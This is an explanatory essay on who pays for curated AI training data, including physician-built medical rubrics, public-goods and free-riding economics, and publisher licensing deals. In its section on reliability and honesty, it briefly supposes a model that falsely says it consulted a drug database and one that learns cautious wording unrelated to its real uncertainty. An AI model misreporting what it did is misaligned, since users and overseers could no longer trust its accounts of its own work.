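# Who Pays for Curated Training Data, and Is It a Public Good?

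## Curated training data and the meaning of a public good

Curated training data is material that people have selected, checked, labeled or written for an AI model to learn from. Examples include cleaned collections of text and code, expert answers to hard questions, records of which of two answers a rater preferred, and practice tasks that come with a grader. People usually contrast it with text scraped from the web in bulk, although the line is blurry because developers filter scraped text too.

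Curated training data takes skilled labor to make but costs almost nothing to copy. Economists expect markets to produce too little of a good when people can benefit from it without paying, and some advocates want public money for AI data on roughly these grounds. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly funded AI infrastructure, called for investment in high-quality, permanently open datasets. A subsidy might also make models more honest and reliable, but that is a separate claim, because more curated data might do little for honesty even if it is in short supply, and private firms might already buy enough of the data that does help.

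### One medical question on its way into a model

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that could turn a chatbot user's medical question, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, into training data. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese company Ant Group, began with 103,575 user prompts from datasets that others had already released, so collection cost them next to nothing. Each prompt came with competing model answers and a record of which one an ordinary rater preferred. The team then used GPT-5.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, to select the 7,034 medical prompts.

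To label the data, three physicians then read each pair of answers and chose the better one. All three agreed on 55.2 percent of the questions, and the majority decided the rest. Their choices matched the original preferences only 60 to 64 percent of the time. On more than a third of the questions, training on those free labels instead would have pushed a model toward the answer that most of the physicians thought worse.

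A preference alone doesn't show why one answer was better, so GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question, a checklist of 7 to 20 items for grading any answer. For the ibuprofen question, one item might be a warning that the drug can raise blood pressure. One physician marked errors and omissions in the draft, and a second audited the changes. If they didn't both agree, the rubric went back for another round. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

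All this took 111 physicians a total of 632.2 hours. At $24 an hour, the work cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 a question. The recorded time averages less than five and a half minutes per question, though each question should have had at least five separate readings by a physician, so either the readings were quick or the total leaves out some of the work.

Checking can cost far more. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write rubrics for grading AI-drafted visit notes. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for one written by a model. Little more than half of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics passed the acceptance test, which required a scoring program to rank the clinician's favorite note above their least favorite across three runs. The rubrics were used to test a product rather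 than train a model, but the labor is much the same. Costs also depend on local wages. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of patient questions in Bangla, physicians in Bangladesh earned roughly 360 to 450 taka an hour, or three to four dollars.

Finally, Lyu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the ClinAlign questions. The model generated eight answers to each question, a larger model scored them against the rubric, and the training algorithm adjusted the small model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Its score on the hard portion of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models, rose from 5.2 to 22.9 percent with the physician-revised rubrics and to 21.2 percent with the original machine-drafted ones. The revision by itself therefore added 1.7 points there and 4.1 on the full test, while a separate safety and ethics score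 came out 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics than with the drafts. These differences measure only the effect of the physicians' revisions, not their whole contribution, because the drafts already rested on the physicians' choices between answers, and the paper reports no run without those choices.

The training method also matters. In a pilot, the same team had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions using the official rubrics, then trained the small model to imitate those answers. The small model's scores rose from 41.3 to about 52 percent on those questions but showed no lasting gain on 2,000 questions the team had held back.

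### Where the data enters training

The physicians' rubrics came in at a late stage of training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Curation at this stage is mostly filtering. Teams remove duplicates and harmful pages and adjust the mix of topics and sources. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes it as "knowledge without behavior."

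Post-training teaches a model how to behave. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good example answers, and then moves on to training with ratings and graded tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as requiring a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labor, though machine-written data now replaces some of that labor.

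Preference data, such as the physicians' choices above, records which of several answers a rater preferred. In the standard method, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains it, developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate "reward model" to predict what raters will like, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly with it. A simpler variant skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

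Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe an imitation spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region and the grader compares it with a reference solution. A task is useless if the model always fails or always succeeds, because RL works by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

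The ClinAlign rubrics acted as graders of this sort. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) goes further by having a model that learned partly from medical rubrics write new criteria during training. Its criteria were 92.7 percent consistent with those that medical experts chose, though another language model judged the consistency.

### Four types of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and nonrival if it does not. It is excludable if the owner can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy. The label a physician produces is nonrival, although the hour spent labeling data is rival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of a million labeled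 images, which any number of firms can train on at once without leaving less for others.

| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an hour of a physician's labor | Club good: a licensed archive; a secret set of expert tasks |
| Not excludable | Common resource: a public exam that loses its value when developers train on it | Public good: an open dataset; a web page open to any crawler |

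An open dataset most clearly fits the definition of a public good. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, came with a release of roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which anyone can download without using them up. A licensed archive, such as a newspaper's back issues, is more like a cinema, because the publisher can sell access to several developers and exclude others.

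A secret set of expert tasks is also a club good, often with a single member, though the category doesn't fit perfectly. The tasks do not wear out when a second developer trains on them, but the first developer loses its lead. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so a large part of what the buyer pays for is exclusivity.

The table's example of a common resource also fits the category less neatly than a fishery does. Copying an exam leaves the text intact, but once developers have trained on the questions, a high score is weak evidence of any model's ability. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes such contamination as rivalry in practice in a good that is nonrival in principle.

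The data alone doesn't determine any of these classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology made it practical to exclude listeners. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes theft. The glossary of *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) accordingly calls a good non-excludable when keeping people out is "prohibitively costly or impractical."

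Website owners have fairly recently begun posting instructions that restrict crawling and AI use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think this has made data effectively excludable, which seems a little strong, because the instructions keep out only crawlers whose operators respect them or fear the law. Encryption excludes people more reliably, as does building tasks in-house and keeping them secret. Selling data makes exclusion harder again, because buyers have to examine a dataset to judge it, and they could then copy it.

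The ClinAlign rubrics are a club good while they are on a company server and only the company can use them. The team has promised to release them once the paper is accepted, which would make them a public good without any change to their content.

### What counts as too little

A good is underprovided when one more unit would be worth more to all its users combined than it would cost to produce. Suppose one more physician-checked question costs $2.16 and is worth $1 to each of five developers. The question is worth making because together they would gain $5, but no developer would pay for it alone. If the five can't agree to share the cost, or each waits for another to pay, the question won't get written.

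That definition does not depend on total spending. In September 2025, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite, the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The figure is good evidence that such tasks are worth a lot to one buyer, but it does not show whether the next task would be worth more to everyone together than it costs. Some of the money may also pay for duplicates. If three developers each commission their own secret version of the same spreadsheet exercise, spending triples but the variety of exercises does not increase.

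Developers spend far more on computing than on environments, but that doesn't show that they spend too little on data either, because the two budgets need not be equal for the data budget to be right. Applying the benchmark requires evidence about the value of additional data. Lyu and colleagues provide some limited evidence. With computing held constant, their model's score kept rising as they increased the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 20,000, though the gains shrank toward the end. This result measures the benefit to one developer on one test, which is far less than the sum of benefits to all users.

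Data that already exists can also be underused because too few people have access to it. Jones and Tonetti imagine hospitals that each train skin cancer software only on their own patients' images, although software trained on all the hospitals' images would diagnose better. A hospital may keep its images to itself because it would gain too little from selling them widely or because it fears helping a competitor. Paying to collect more images would not solve this problem.

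### Reliability and honesty

Reliability is how consistently a model's answers are correct. Honesty is whether its statements match what it represents as true and how uncertain it is. A model can have either one without the other.

A model that answers 98 of 100 drug questions correctly is accurate but dishonest if it adds each time that it has just consulted a current drug database, when it has consulted nothing and its internal state represents that fact. A second model, trained on outdated leaflets, might get only 60 of the 100 right, but it is honest if it gives the answers it represents as most likely and attaches about 60 percent confidence to them.

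A grader that compares answers with a reference would favor the first model. Physicians can write rubrics that reward caution. Lyu and colleagues drew general principles from physician-written rubrics, one of which requires answers on serious topics to state their limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis. But a model can learn to produce cautious wording whether or not it matches the model's own uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and misleading advice among its reliability failures. Whether such failures are dishonest depends on what the model represented as true when it produced them.

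### Who bears the cost

Payment here includes unpaid work as well as money.

- Developers pay experts and labelers, either directly or through vendors.
- Content buyers pay publishers and platforms for access to archives that already exist. Most of them are AI developers too, making a different kind of purchase.
- Governments fund open collections or require researchers to share their data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, as an example of an open commons.
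- Charities and other nonprofits finance open releases, such as the prompts that came with *Olmo 3*.
- Volunteers write, correct and rate material without a wage.
- Unpaid authors bear the cost of writing what others later scrape or sell. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 17 paid only an intermediary and left out the people who had created the material.

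## What economic theory predicts about spending on shared data

Five developers would all use the $2.16 question, but none would buy it alone. Economists call the general rule for such cases Samuelson's condition. Paul Samuelson stated it mathematically in a 1954 article, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure," and traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

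For a rival good, the efficient amount is the one at which each buyer's benefit from the last unit equals its cost. For a nonrival good, the benefits of all the users add up. Suppose M items of data exist, one more would cost c, and Bᵢ′(M) is what that extra item would be worth to user i. With n users, the efficient amount satisfies

B₁′(M) + B₂′(M) + … + Bₙ′(M) = c

A user acting alone stops buying when its own benefit from one more item falls to c, which happens sooner because each extra item is worth less as the dataset grows. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the rule assumes taxes do not distort behavior. A tax that discourages work costs the economy more than the money it raises, and the benefits of publicly funded data would have to cover that extra cost too.

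### A model of free-riding

Samuelson's condition describes the best outcome for the group, which may be far from what firms choose. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, worked out what self-interested firms would do. In federated learning, several parties train a model together, usually without sharing their raw data. In the paper's simplified version, each firm decides how many data items to produce and sends them to a server, which sends back a trained model.

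A model trained on m items has accuracy

a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m)

where a_opt is the accuracy that unlimited data would give and k measures the difficulty of the task. If the formula gives a negative number, accuracy counts as zero, so a very small dataset is worthless. The square root, which comes from standard statistical results on learning from random samples, makes progress expensive: halving the remaining gap to a_opt takes four times as much data.

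Each item costs c, in the same units as accuracy, so a firm on its own chooses m to maximize a(m) − cm. One more item raises accuracy by √k/m^(3/2). Setting that gain equal to c gives the firm's private optimum:

m* = k^(1/3)c^(−2/3)

If the server gives every firm a model trained on everyone's data, a firm that can already use m* items would gain less than c from adding another, so it adds none. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the pool ends up no larger than the dataset the firm with the lowest costs would have collected alone. That firm pays for all of it. Their example is a law that requires self-driving car companies to share their driving data. The companies would respond by driving less, until each was training on about as much data as before the law.

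### Eight firms and one dataset

The following example, which does not appear in the paper, extends the model to eight equal firms. Let a_opt be 0.95, k be 1,000 and c be 0.000001, so that an item costs a millionth of what perfect accuracy would be worth to a firm. At the ClinAlign price of $2.16 an item, perfect accuracy would be worth $2.16 million to each firm.

If the firms keep their data secret, each buys 1,000^(1/3) × 0.000001^(−2/3) = 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 items. Its accuracy is 0.95 − 2√(1,000/100,000) = 0.75 and its cost is 0.1, so the eight together spend 0.8. If the data is open and the firms free-ride, they buy 100,000 items in all. Accuracy is still 0.75, but the total cost is only 0.1. (Because the firms are identical, the model does not determine which of them pays.)

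Under Samuelson's condition, the joint optimum is the point where the last item's combined benefit to all eight firms equals its cost, so 8√k/M^(3/2) = c. The solution is M = 8^(2/3) × m*, or four times the private optimum. The firms should buy 400,000 items between them, which would give each an accuracy of 0.85 at a total cost of 0.4.

| Arrangement | Items each firm can use | Accuracy | Total cost | Combined benefit minus cost |
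|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret data | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Open data with free-riding | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Joint optimum | 400,000 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

When firms keep their data secret, the industry spends twice as much as it should, yet each firm has only a quarter of the data it should have. A firm could therefore be short of data even with a budget as large as the one Anthropic reportedly discussed.

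Even with free-riding, open data leaves the firms better off than secrecy because they pay for one dataset instead of eight. But they stop buying items far too early, when the next one would still be worth eight times as much to the group as it costs. An informal agreement to share the cost would be fragile. If each firm promised to buy 50,000 of the 400,000 items, a firm that broke its promise would save 0.05 and lose only about 0.007 in accuracy.

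The amount of wasteful duplication depends on how quickly data improves a model. Jones and Tonetti fitted curves to published image recognition results and found that doubling the number of images cut the error rate by less than 6 percent on average. If a curve that flat replaces the square root, eight secretive firms would overspend by only about 17 percent in total, but each would have about a seventh of the efficient amount of data. The prediction of a data shortage is therefore more robust than the prediction of overspending.

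The problem is most severe when data is expensive. Suppose an item costs 0.0001, a hundred times as much as before. A firm's best possible result on its own is a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3), which is now negative, so it buys nothing. Opening the data doesn't help, because no firm has bought any. Yet if the eight firms bought about 18,600 items together, they would reach an accuracy of 0.49 and gain about 2.0 in total after costs. Expert-written data for a narrow field seems most likely to have this problem.

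### Tying accuracy to contributions

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no payments between firms. The server gives each firm a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the firm has contributed. A firm that contributes up to m* items gets only the model it could have trained on its own data. Beyond that point, each further item brings the firm additional accuracy worth slightly more than the item costs, until its model is as accurate as the whole pool allows. The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on part of the pool or by adding noise. In equilibrium, every firm contributes enough to get the full model, so the server never has to do this.

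In the eight-firm example, each firm would contribute about 256,000 items, for a total of roughly 2.05 million. Accuracy would rise to 0.91 and the total cost to 2.05. The dataset would be about five times the joint optimum, and the firms' combined net benefit would fall back to 5.2, the same as under secrecy. The goal in the paper is to collect as much data as possible without driving any firm away, so the whole gain from cooperation goes into buying more data. The people who use the models receive the benefit. A dataset this large would be worth its cost only if the last item brought people outside the eight firms more than ten times the benefit it brought the firms.

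A gentler rule could reach the joint optimum. If a consortium charged each firm 0.05 and shut out any that refused, a member would net 0.80, compared with 0.65 for a firm on its own, so all eight would join. But both schemes depend on exclusion. A server can withhold accuracy only if firms can't download the data elsewhere, so the remedy works for a club good but not for an open dataset. Someone would also have to check the contributions. The model treats every item as genuine and equally useful, but Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that firms might submit fakes if no one checked.

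### When a rival's gain is the payer's loss

Real developers also compete, which the analysis so far has left out, and a firm that shares its data may help a rival take its customers. Jones and Tonetti build their model around this fear. In their numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face an additional 20 percent yearly risk of losing its market to a newcomer. Firms therefore sell only 13 percent of their data, when the best figure, allowing for consumers' privacy, would be 56 percent. The resulting welfare loss is equivalent to giving up about 7 percent of consumption.

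Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for the American economy. The result also depends on firms facing a serious risk of displacement. When that risk is low enough, firms in the model sell more data than is socially desirable.

The proposed solution is to give consumers ownership of the data. Consumers have no market position to defend, so in the model they sell 49 percent of it, and welfare comes within 1 percent of the optimum. This solution is harder to apply to curated data. Data in the model is a free by-product of sales, as when a car records its own trips, while a physician's labels exist only because someone paid for them. The closest equivalent to the consumer is probably an independent data vendor, which has no chatbot of its own to protect and can sell to every developer.

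Competition also changes the eight-firm example. Suppose half of what a firm gains from better accuracy is business taken from the other seven. When data is open, all the firms improve together and none takes business from the others, so free-riding firms would together buy only about 63,000 items instead of 100,000. The joint optimum for the firms also falls, from 400,000 items to about 252,000. But each firm would still buy 100,000 items in secret, since private data does bring in rivals' customers. Rivalry therefore weakens the incentive to pay for open data but preserves the incentive to buy duplicate data privately. These optima leave out the gains to customers, who benefit from switching to a more accurate product even if the seller's profit comes at a competitor's expense.

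Competitors sometimes have reason to share data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model two firms, such as taxi companies with traffic data, deciding whether to exchange all their data. A firm agrees only if its rival holds a large enough part of the combined data. The required part is larger when the products are similar, because the firms then compete for the same customers, and when the learning task is easy, because extra data then adds less. By their formula for firms that compete on quantity and whose costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, a rival would need to hold about 39 percent of the total if the products were close substitutes (a similarity of 0.8 out of 1), and about 31 percent at a similarity of 0.4. Two firms with equal amounts of data would always agree to an exchange.

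Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* for firms that compete on price. The firm with less data always wants to pool, but the firm with more agrees only if competition is mild or the gap in their data is small. A payment from the firm with less data can persuade the other to pool only when competition is intermediate.

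These two models suggest that leading developers with comparable datasets might trade data with each other but refuse to trade with smaller companies. But both models take the data that firms already own as given, so they leave out whether a firm that expects to share its data would buy less of it, which is the problem Karimireddy and colleagues identify.

Sharing existing material can even reduce the production of new data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) considers a publisher whose AI rival can either use the publisher's archive or pay experts for equivalent material. In one example, the publisher shares 68 percent of its archive and pays the AI company to take it. Hiring experts is then no longer worthwhile for the AI company, and the publisher keeps 32 percent of the audience. If the publisher had shared nothing, the AI company would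 have bought a full set of expert data and taken every reader. This result assumes that expert data can fully replace the archive, which is doubtful for much specialized work, but it is still a reason not to assume that more licensing means more curated data.

### Different needs and the case for secrecy

In the eight-firm example, all the firms want the same data. If each needed different data, such as contracts, X-rays or Bengali conversations, their secret datasets would not overlap and the firms would gain little from sharing. In an intermediate case, where four firms need medical data and four need legal data, each group's joint optimum would be about 252,000 items. Firms that each bought 100,000 items in secret would still fall short of that, but by less than when all eight want the same data.

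Even developers working on the same subject may value a dataset differently. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data's value depends on what the buyer already holds and how it plans to use the data. Easy medical questions are worth little to a company whose model already answers them. Samuelson's condition still applies, but the sum has to use each firm's actual benefit. Multiplying one firm's benefit by the number of firms will usually overstate the total.

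The other objection is that underprovision may not arise if owners can keep data secret. Secrecy does restore an incentive to invest, because it lets a firm keep the benefit of its own spending, as the premium for exclusive deals suggests. But a firm that buys for itself still ignores what the same items would be worth to others, so each of the eight firms stops at 100,000 items however well it guards them. Secrecy may also be incomplete, since rivals can learn something from a model's published outputs, and this would reduce spending further.

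Selling access to many buyers is a better use of exclusion. Suppose a vendor produced the 400,000 items and sold them to all eight firms. A firm nets 0.65 on its own and would have an accuracy of 0.85 with the vendor's data, so it would pay up to 0.20. The vendor could collect up to 1.6 in total for data that cost 0.4 to make. Because the buyers are identical, it could charge for the full benefit of each additional item, so it would choose the efficient amount. On these assumptions, no subsidy is necessary.

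The assumptions are demanding. The vendor must know what each buyer would pay, buyers must not resell the data, and no buyer can be willing to pay more to keep it from rivals. *Monopolistic Data Dumping* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2025) studies a monopolist that cannot tell its customers apart. Some customers want to know the current value of a quantity that changes over time, while others want its long-run average. Those who want the current value will pay more. To stop them from choosing a cheap plan, the monopolist may withhold current data from the others, even though giving them access would cost nothing. It also stores too little current data and too much old data compared with the social optimum, and in some cases too much data overall.

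### Why data is hard to sell

A vendor also has to persuade buyers that its data is worth the price. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer can't know what information is worth until it has seen it, but by then it has "in effect acquired it without cost." Any buyer can also reproduce the information cheaply and compete with the seller. If the seller tries to avoid this by using the information only in its own business, others who might have used it better go without.

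Arrow argued that a free-enterprise economy would very likely devote too few resources to invention, and that legal rights only partly solve this problem. They let an inventor charge for information, but once the information exists it costs almost nothing to pass on, so any price above that cost excludes some people who could have used it. Without a price, there is no commercial reason to produce it. Arrow was writing about new knowledge, such as the discovery that a metal resists heat, but a file of expert answers has the same properties. It may be even easier to copy, since the buyer does not need to understand it.

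The problem is less serious when the data doesn't exist yet. A developer that hires physicians to write rubrics is buying their time, and has nothing to copy until it signs a contract. This may be one reason developers commission so much data instead of buying it ready-made. But the developer still has to judge whether the physicians did careful work.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how uncertainty about quality can destroy a market. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from trading every car. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore 0.5, which is worth just 0.75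 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Cutting the price to 0.75 drives away the owners of the best remaining cars and lowers the average again. The same thing happens at any price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof's argument about used cars also applies to sets of labeled answers. A vendor that pays two physicians to check every item has higher costs than one that pays a single hurried reader. If buyers can't see the difference, both vendors get the same price, and the careful one either checks less carefully or leaves the market. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so the careful vendor pays to improve its competitors' reputation.

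Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call these two problems together a "verification paradox." Uncertain legal status worsens it, because inspecting the data won't show whether the seller had the right to sell it.

A data market is still possible. Vendors can offer samples, developers can train a small model on part of a dataset before buying the rest, and a vendor that hopes for repeat orders has a reputation to protect. But even experts find quality hard to judge. The ClinAlign physicians often disagreed with one another, so a buyer who found a disputed label could not easily tell carelessness from honest disagreement. The lemons problem is likely to be worst for new vendors and in specialized subjects where the buyer has no experts, and mildest where a program can check the answers.

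### Users and third parties

A second spillover runs from developers to users and to people who have never used the product. If a model invents a drug interaction, a user who stops taking a medicine because of it bears the harm. A patient can also be harmed when a doctor relies on a false summary. Unlike free-riding between developers, this spillover could cause underprovision even if there were only one developer and it kept all its data secret.

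Its size depends on how much of the harm already affects the developer's profits. Karimireddy and colleagues give three ways it might. A more accurate self-driving system could increase sales and reduce lawsuits, and the company may have to reach a minimum level of accuracy to satisfy safety regulators. The benefit that a firm weighs against the cost of data can include all three, so adding the full value of safer cars would count some of that benefit twice.

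Customers pass the cost of errors on to developers most effectively when they suffer from those errors and can measure them. A hospital that has to compensate patients injured by bad drug advice will pay more for an advice system that makes fewer mistakes. This gives the system's developer a reason to buy better data, even though the patients never deal with the developer. Similarly, a software company can run a coding model's output and switch suppliers if too much of it fails. In such cases the remaining spillover could be small.

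A developer bears much less of the loss when its free chatbot gives a bad answer that nobody traces back to the chatbot, or falsely accuses someone who isn't a customer. The person accused has no subscription to cancel, so pressure on the developer has to come from lawsuits or regulation. A safety threshold gives a developer a reason to reach the required level but doesn't by itself give it a reason to go further. Contracts and insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes. Arrow observed that fire insurance makes owners less careful about preventing fires, and a developer whose insurer or customers pay for its mistakes is in a similar position.

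Competition between developers has mixed effects on their incentive to pay for data. A developer whose model makes errors can lose dissatisfied customers to rivals. But competition also holds prices down, so users keep much of the benefit of a more accurate model and the developer that paid for the data receives less of it.

As a rough illustration using the earlier model, suppose each gain in accuracy brings outsiders an uncompensated benefit half as large as the developer's own. A single developer with secret data would still buy 100,000 items, while the efficient amount would be about 131,000. For eight firms sharing one dataset, the efficient amount would rise from 400,000 to about 524,000. With these numbers, the benefit to outsiders justifies about a third more data, and sharing among eight firms justifies four times as much. The benefit to outsiders would matter more relative to sharing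 if false answers did great damage to others at little cost to the developer.

All of these calculations assume that more data makes a model more accurate, and none includes a term for honesty. They also assume that customers reward accuracy, but customers can do so only if they recognize it, and the gap between ordinary raters and physicians in the ClinAlign project gives some reason to doubt that they do. If paying customers judge answers as those raters did, a developer could lose business by spending money to make its model's answers more accurate.

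## What licensing deals pay for

In theory, a vendor that sells the same dataset to every developer can finance as much data as they jointly need. Content licensing is somewhat similar, because publishers and platforms sell several developers access to the same material. But journalists wrote their articles for readers, and Reddit users wrote their comments for one another. Most licensed content has had some editing or moderation, but nobody prepared it for training a model. Much of it existed before any AI developer offered to pay.

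### Prices

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas listed 24 licensing deals from 2020 to 2025, using announcements, company filings and press reports. Some sellers charge by the unit. HarperCollins licensed nonfiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title. Freepik, an image library, sold about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or three cents each. Video creators received $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage, and independent musicians received €0.30 to €2 a track.

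Large text deals usually have a fixed price. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a continuous feed of posts. OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, now called People Inc., at least $16 million a year plus a variable amount. OpenAI also agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, so the real price may be lower. The reported terms don't include the number of articles, so outsiders can't calculate a price per article.

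Most of these licenses are non-exclusive. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is the only ordinary license that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark as exclusive, and they suggest that exclusivity raised its price. But *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes a three-year deal between News Corp and Meta, worth up to $50 million a year. When that deal became public in March 2026, the OpenAI contract still had about three years to run, so either its exclusivity was narrow or the entry in the table is wrong. In practice, News Corp's content is a club good with at least two paying members.

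Oderinwale and Kazlauskas acknowledge that most data deals are private but call their examples "incomplete but representative." It is hard to see how they could know that. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public because its departing chief executive mentioned it at a company meeting, and the price is still unknown. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, without giving a figure for either. An interview with Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, mentions a "little-discussed" $100 million arrangement between *The New York Times* and Google (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

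The publicly announced deals probably make the market look richer than it is, because listed companies have reason to announce large contracts, while a small publisher that received a small fee, or no offer, has little to announce. Even very large publishers can earn much less than News Corp. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of deals and lawsuits, cites estimates that OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

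### Who receives the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table doesn't match their count of 17 deals that pay only intermediaries and seven that pay the original creators. On whether creators are paid, the table lists nine deals as "no," including those with News Corp and Reddit, and eight as "yes," including a legal settlement. The other seven are marked "unclear," "partial," "variable" or "not applicable," and include two corporate investments and a free public dataset. Creators therefore receive something in about half the deals with a clear answer, although the big news and social media licenses mostly don't pay them.

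HarperCollins splits its $5,000 a title equally with the author. *Le Monde* passes on 25 percent of its AI revenue to its journalists, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to pressure from the journalists' union. Reddit can sell its users' posts because users grant it the rights by accepting its terms of service. A single writer is unlikely to get a separate deal because AI companies don't negotiate over such small amounts of text. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are also in a weak position because they lack the lawyers that large ones have.

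Collective licensing could reduce the cost of negotiating. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take such a license (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). Payments to publishers depend on how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them.

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, is at an earlier stage. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News founded it in February 2026 to agree on common standards for licensing. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that it had more than 40 new members by October. *Press Gazette*, which published that article, is an associate member. Standard terms could let small publishers sell content that would otherwise go unlicensed. But if they also let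 publishers hold out for higher prices, small AI developers might have to do without content that would cost almost nothing to share with them.

### Training or answers

AI developers can train a model on an article, or they can have a chatbot look it up and draw on it when answering a user's question, which is known as retrieval. The article is training data only in the first case, but many contracts cover both uses, and some announcements don't make clear which they cover.

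| Deal | Reported payment | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI, 2023 | Undisclosed | Archive, so probably training |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Training and search |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | Archive and other content; division unclear |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a title | Training |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training and answers |
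| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | AI products; division unclear |
| Associated Press and Anthropic, 2026 | Undisclosed | Answers |
| Yahoo's collective license, 2026 | Depends on use | Answers |
| Condé Nast and Meta, 2026 | Undisclosed | Unclear |

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has sold different products to different developers. It licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to supply Google's Gemini with a real-time feed. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), relying on a report in *Adweek*, says Anthropic's deal covered polling data for the night of the November 2026 elections. Media executives had said in August that Anthropic believed the law already allowed it to use publishers' content and had no plans to license any. Anthropic might have paid for polling data and not an archive because web crawlers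 can often reach old articles but may not be able to reach up-to-the-minute polling data.

Meta's deals are harder to classify. Davies writes that Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025 to "incorporate their content" into its Llama model, which could mean using it for training or in answers. A People Inc. executive has called his company's contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal," which also leaves the use unclear. A consultant quoted by Davies thinks Condé Nast's articles on products and lifestyle would support Meta's shopping features. That suggests use in answers, but it is his view of the articles' value, not a contract term.

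### Whether training is fading

By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals now emphasize it. These figures are not directly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it. Amazon's contract with *The New York Times* allows both training and the display of excerpts, so it would count under the 2024 measure but might not under the later one.

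The share of deals that include training could also fall while their number stays the same. If 27 of 30 deals included training in one year and 27 of 60 did in another, the share would drop from 90 to 45 percent. Neither of Kelly's figures accounts for deal size, and a few large archive licenses could be worth more than dozens of small contracts for current news.

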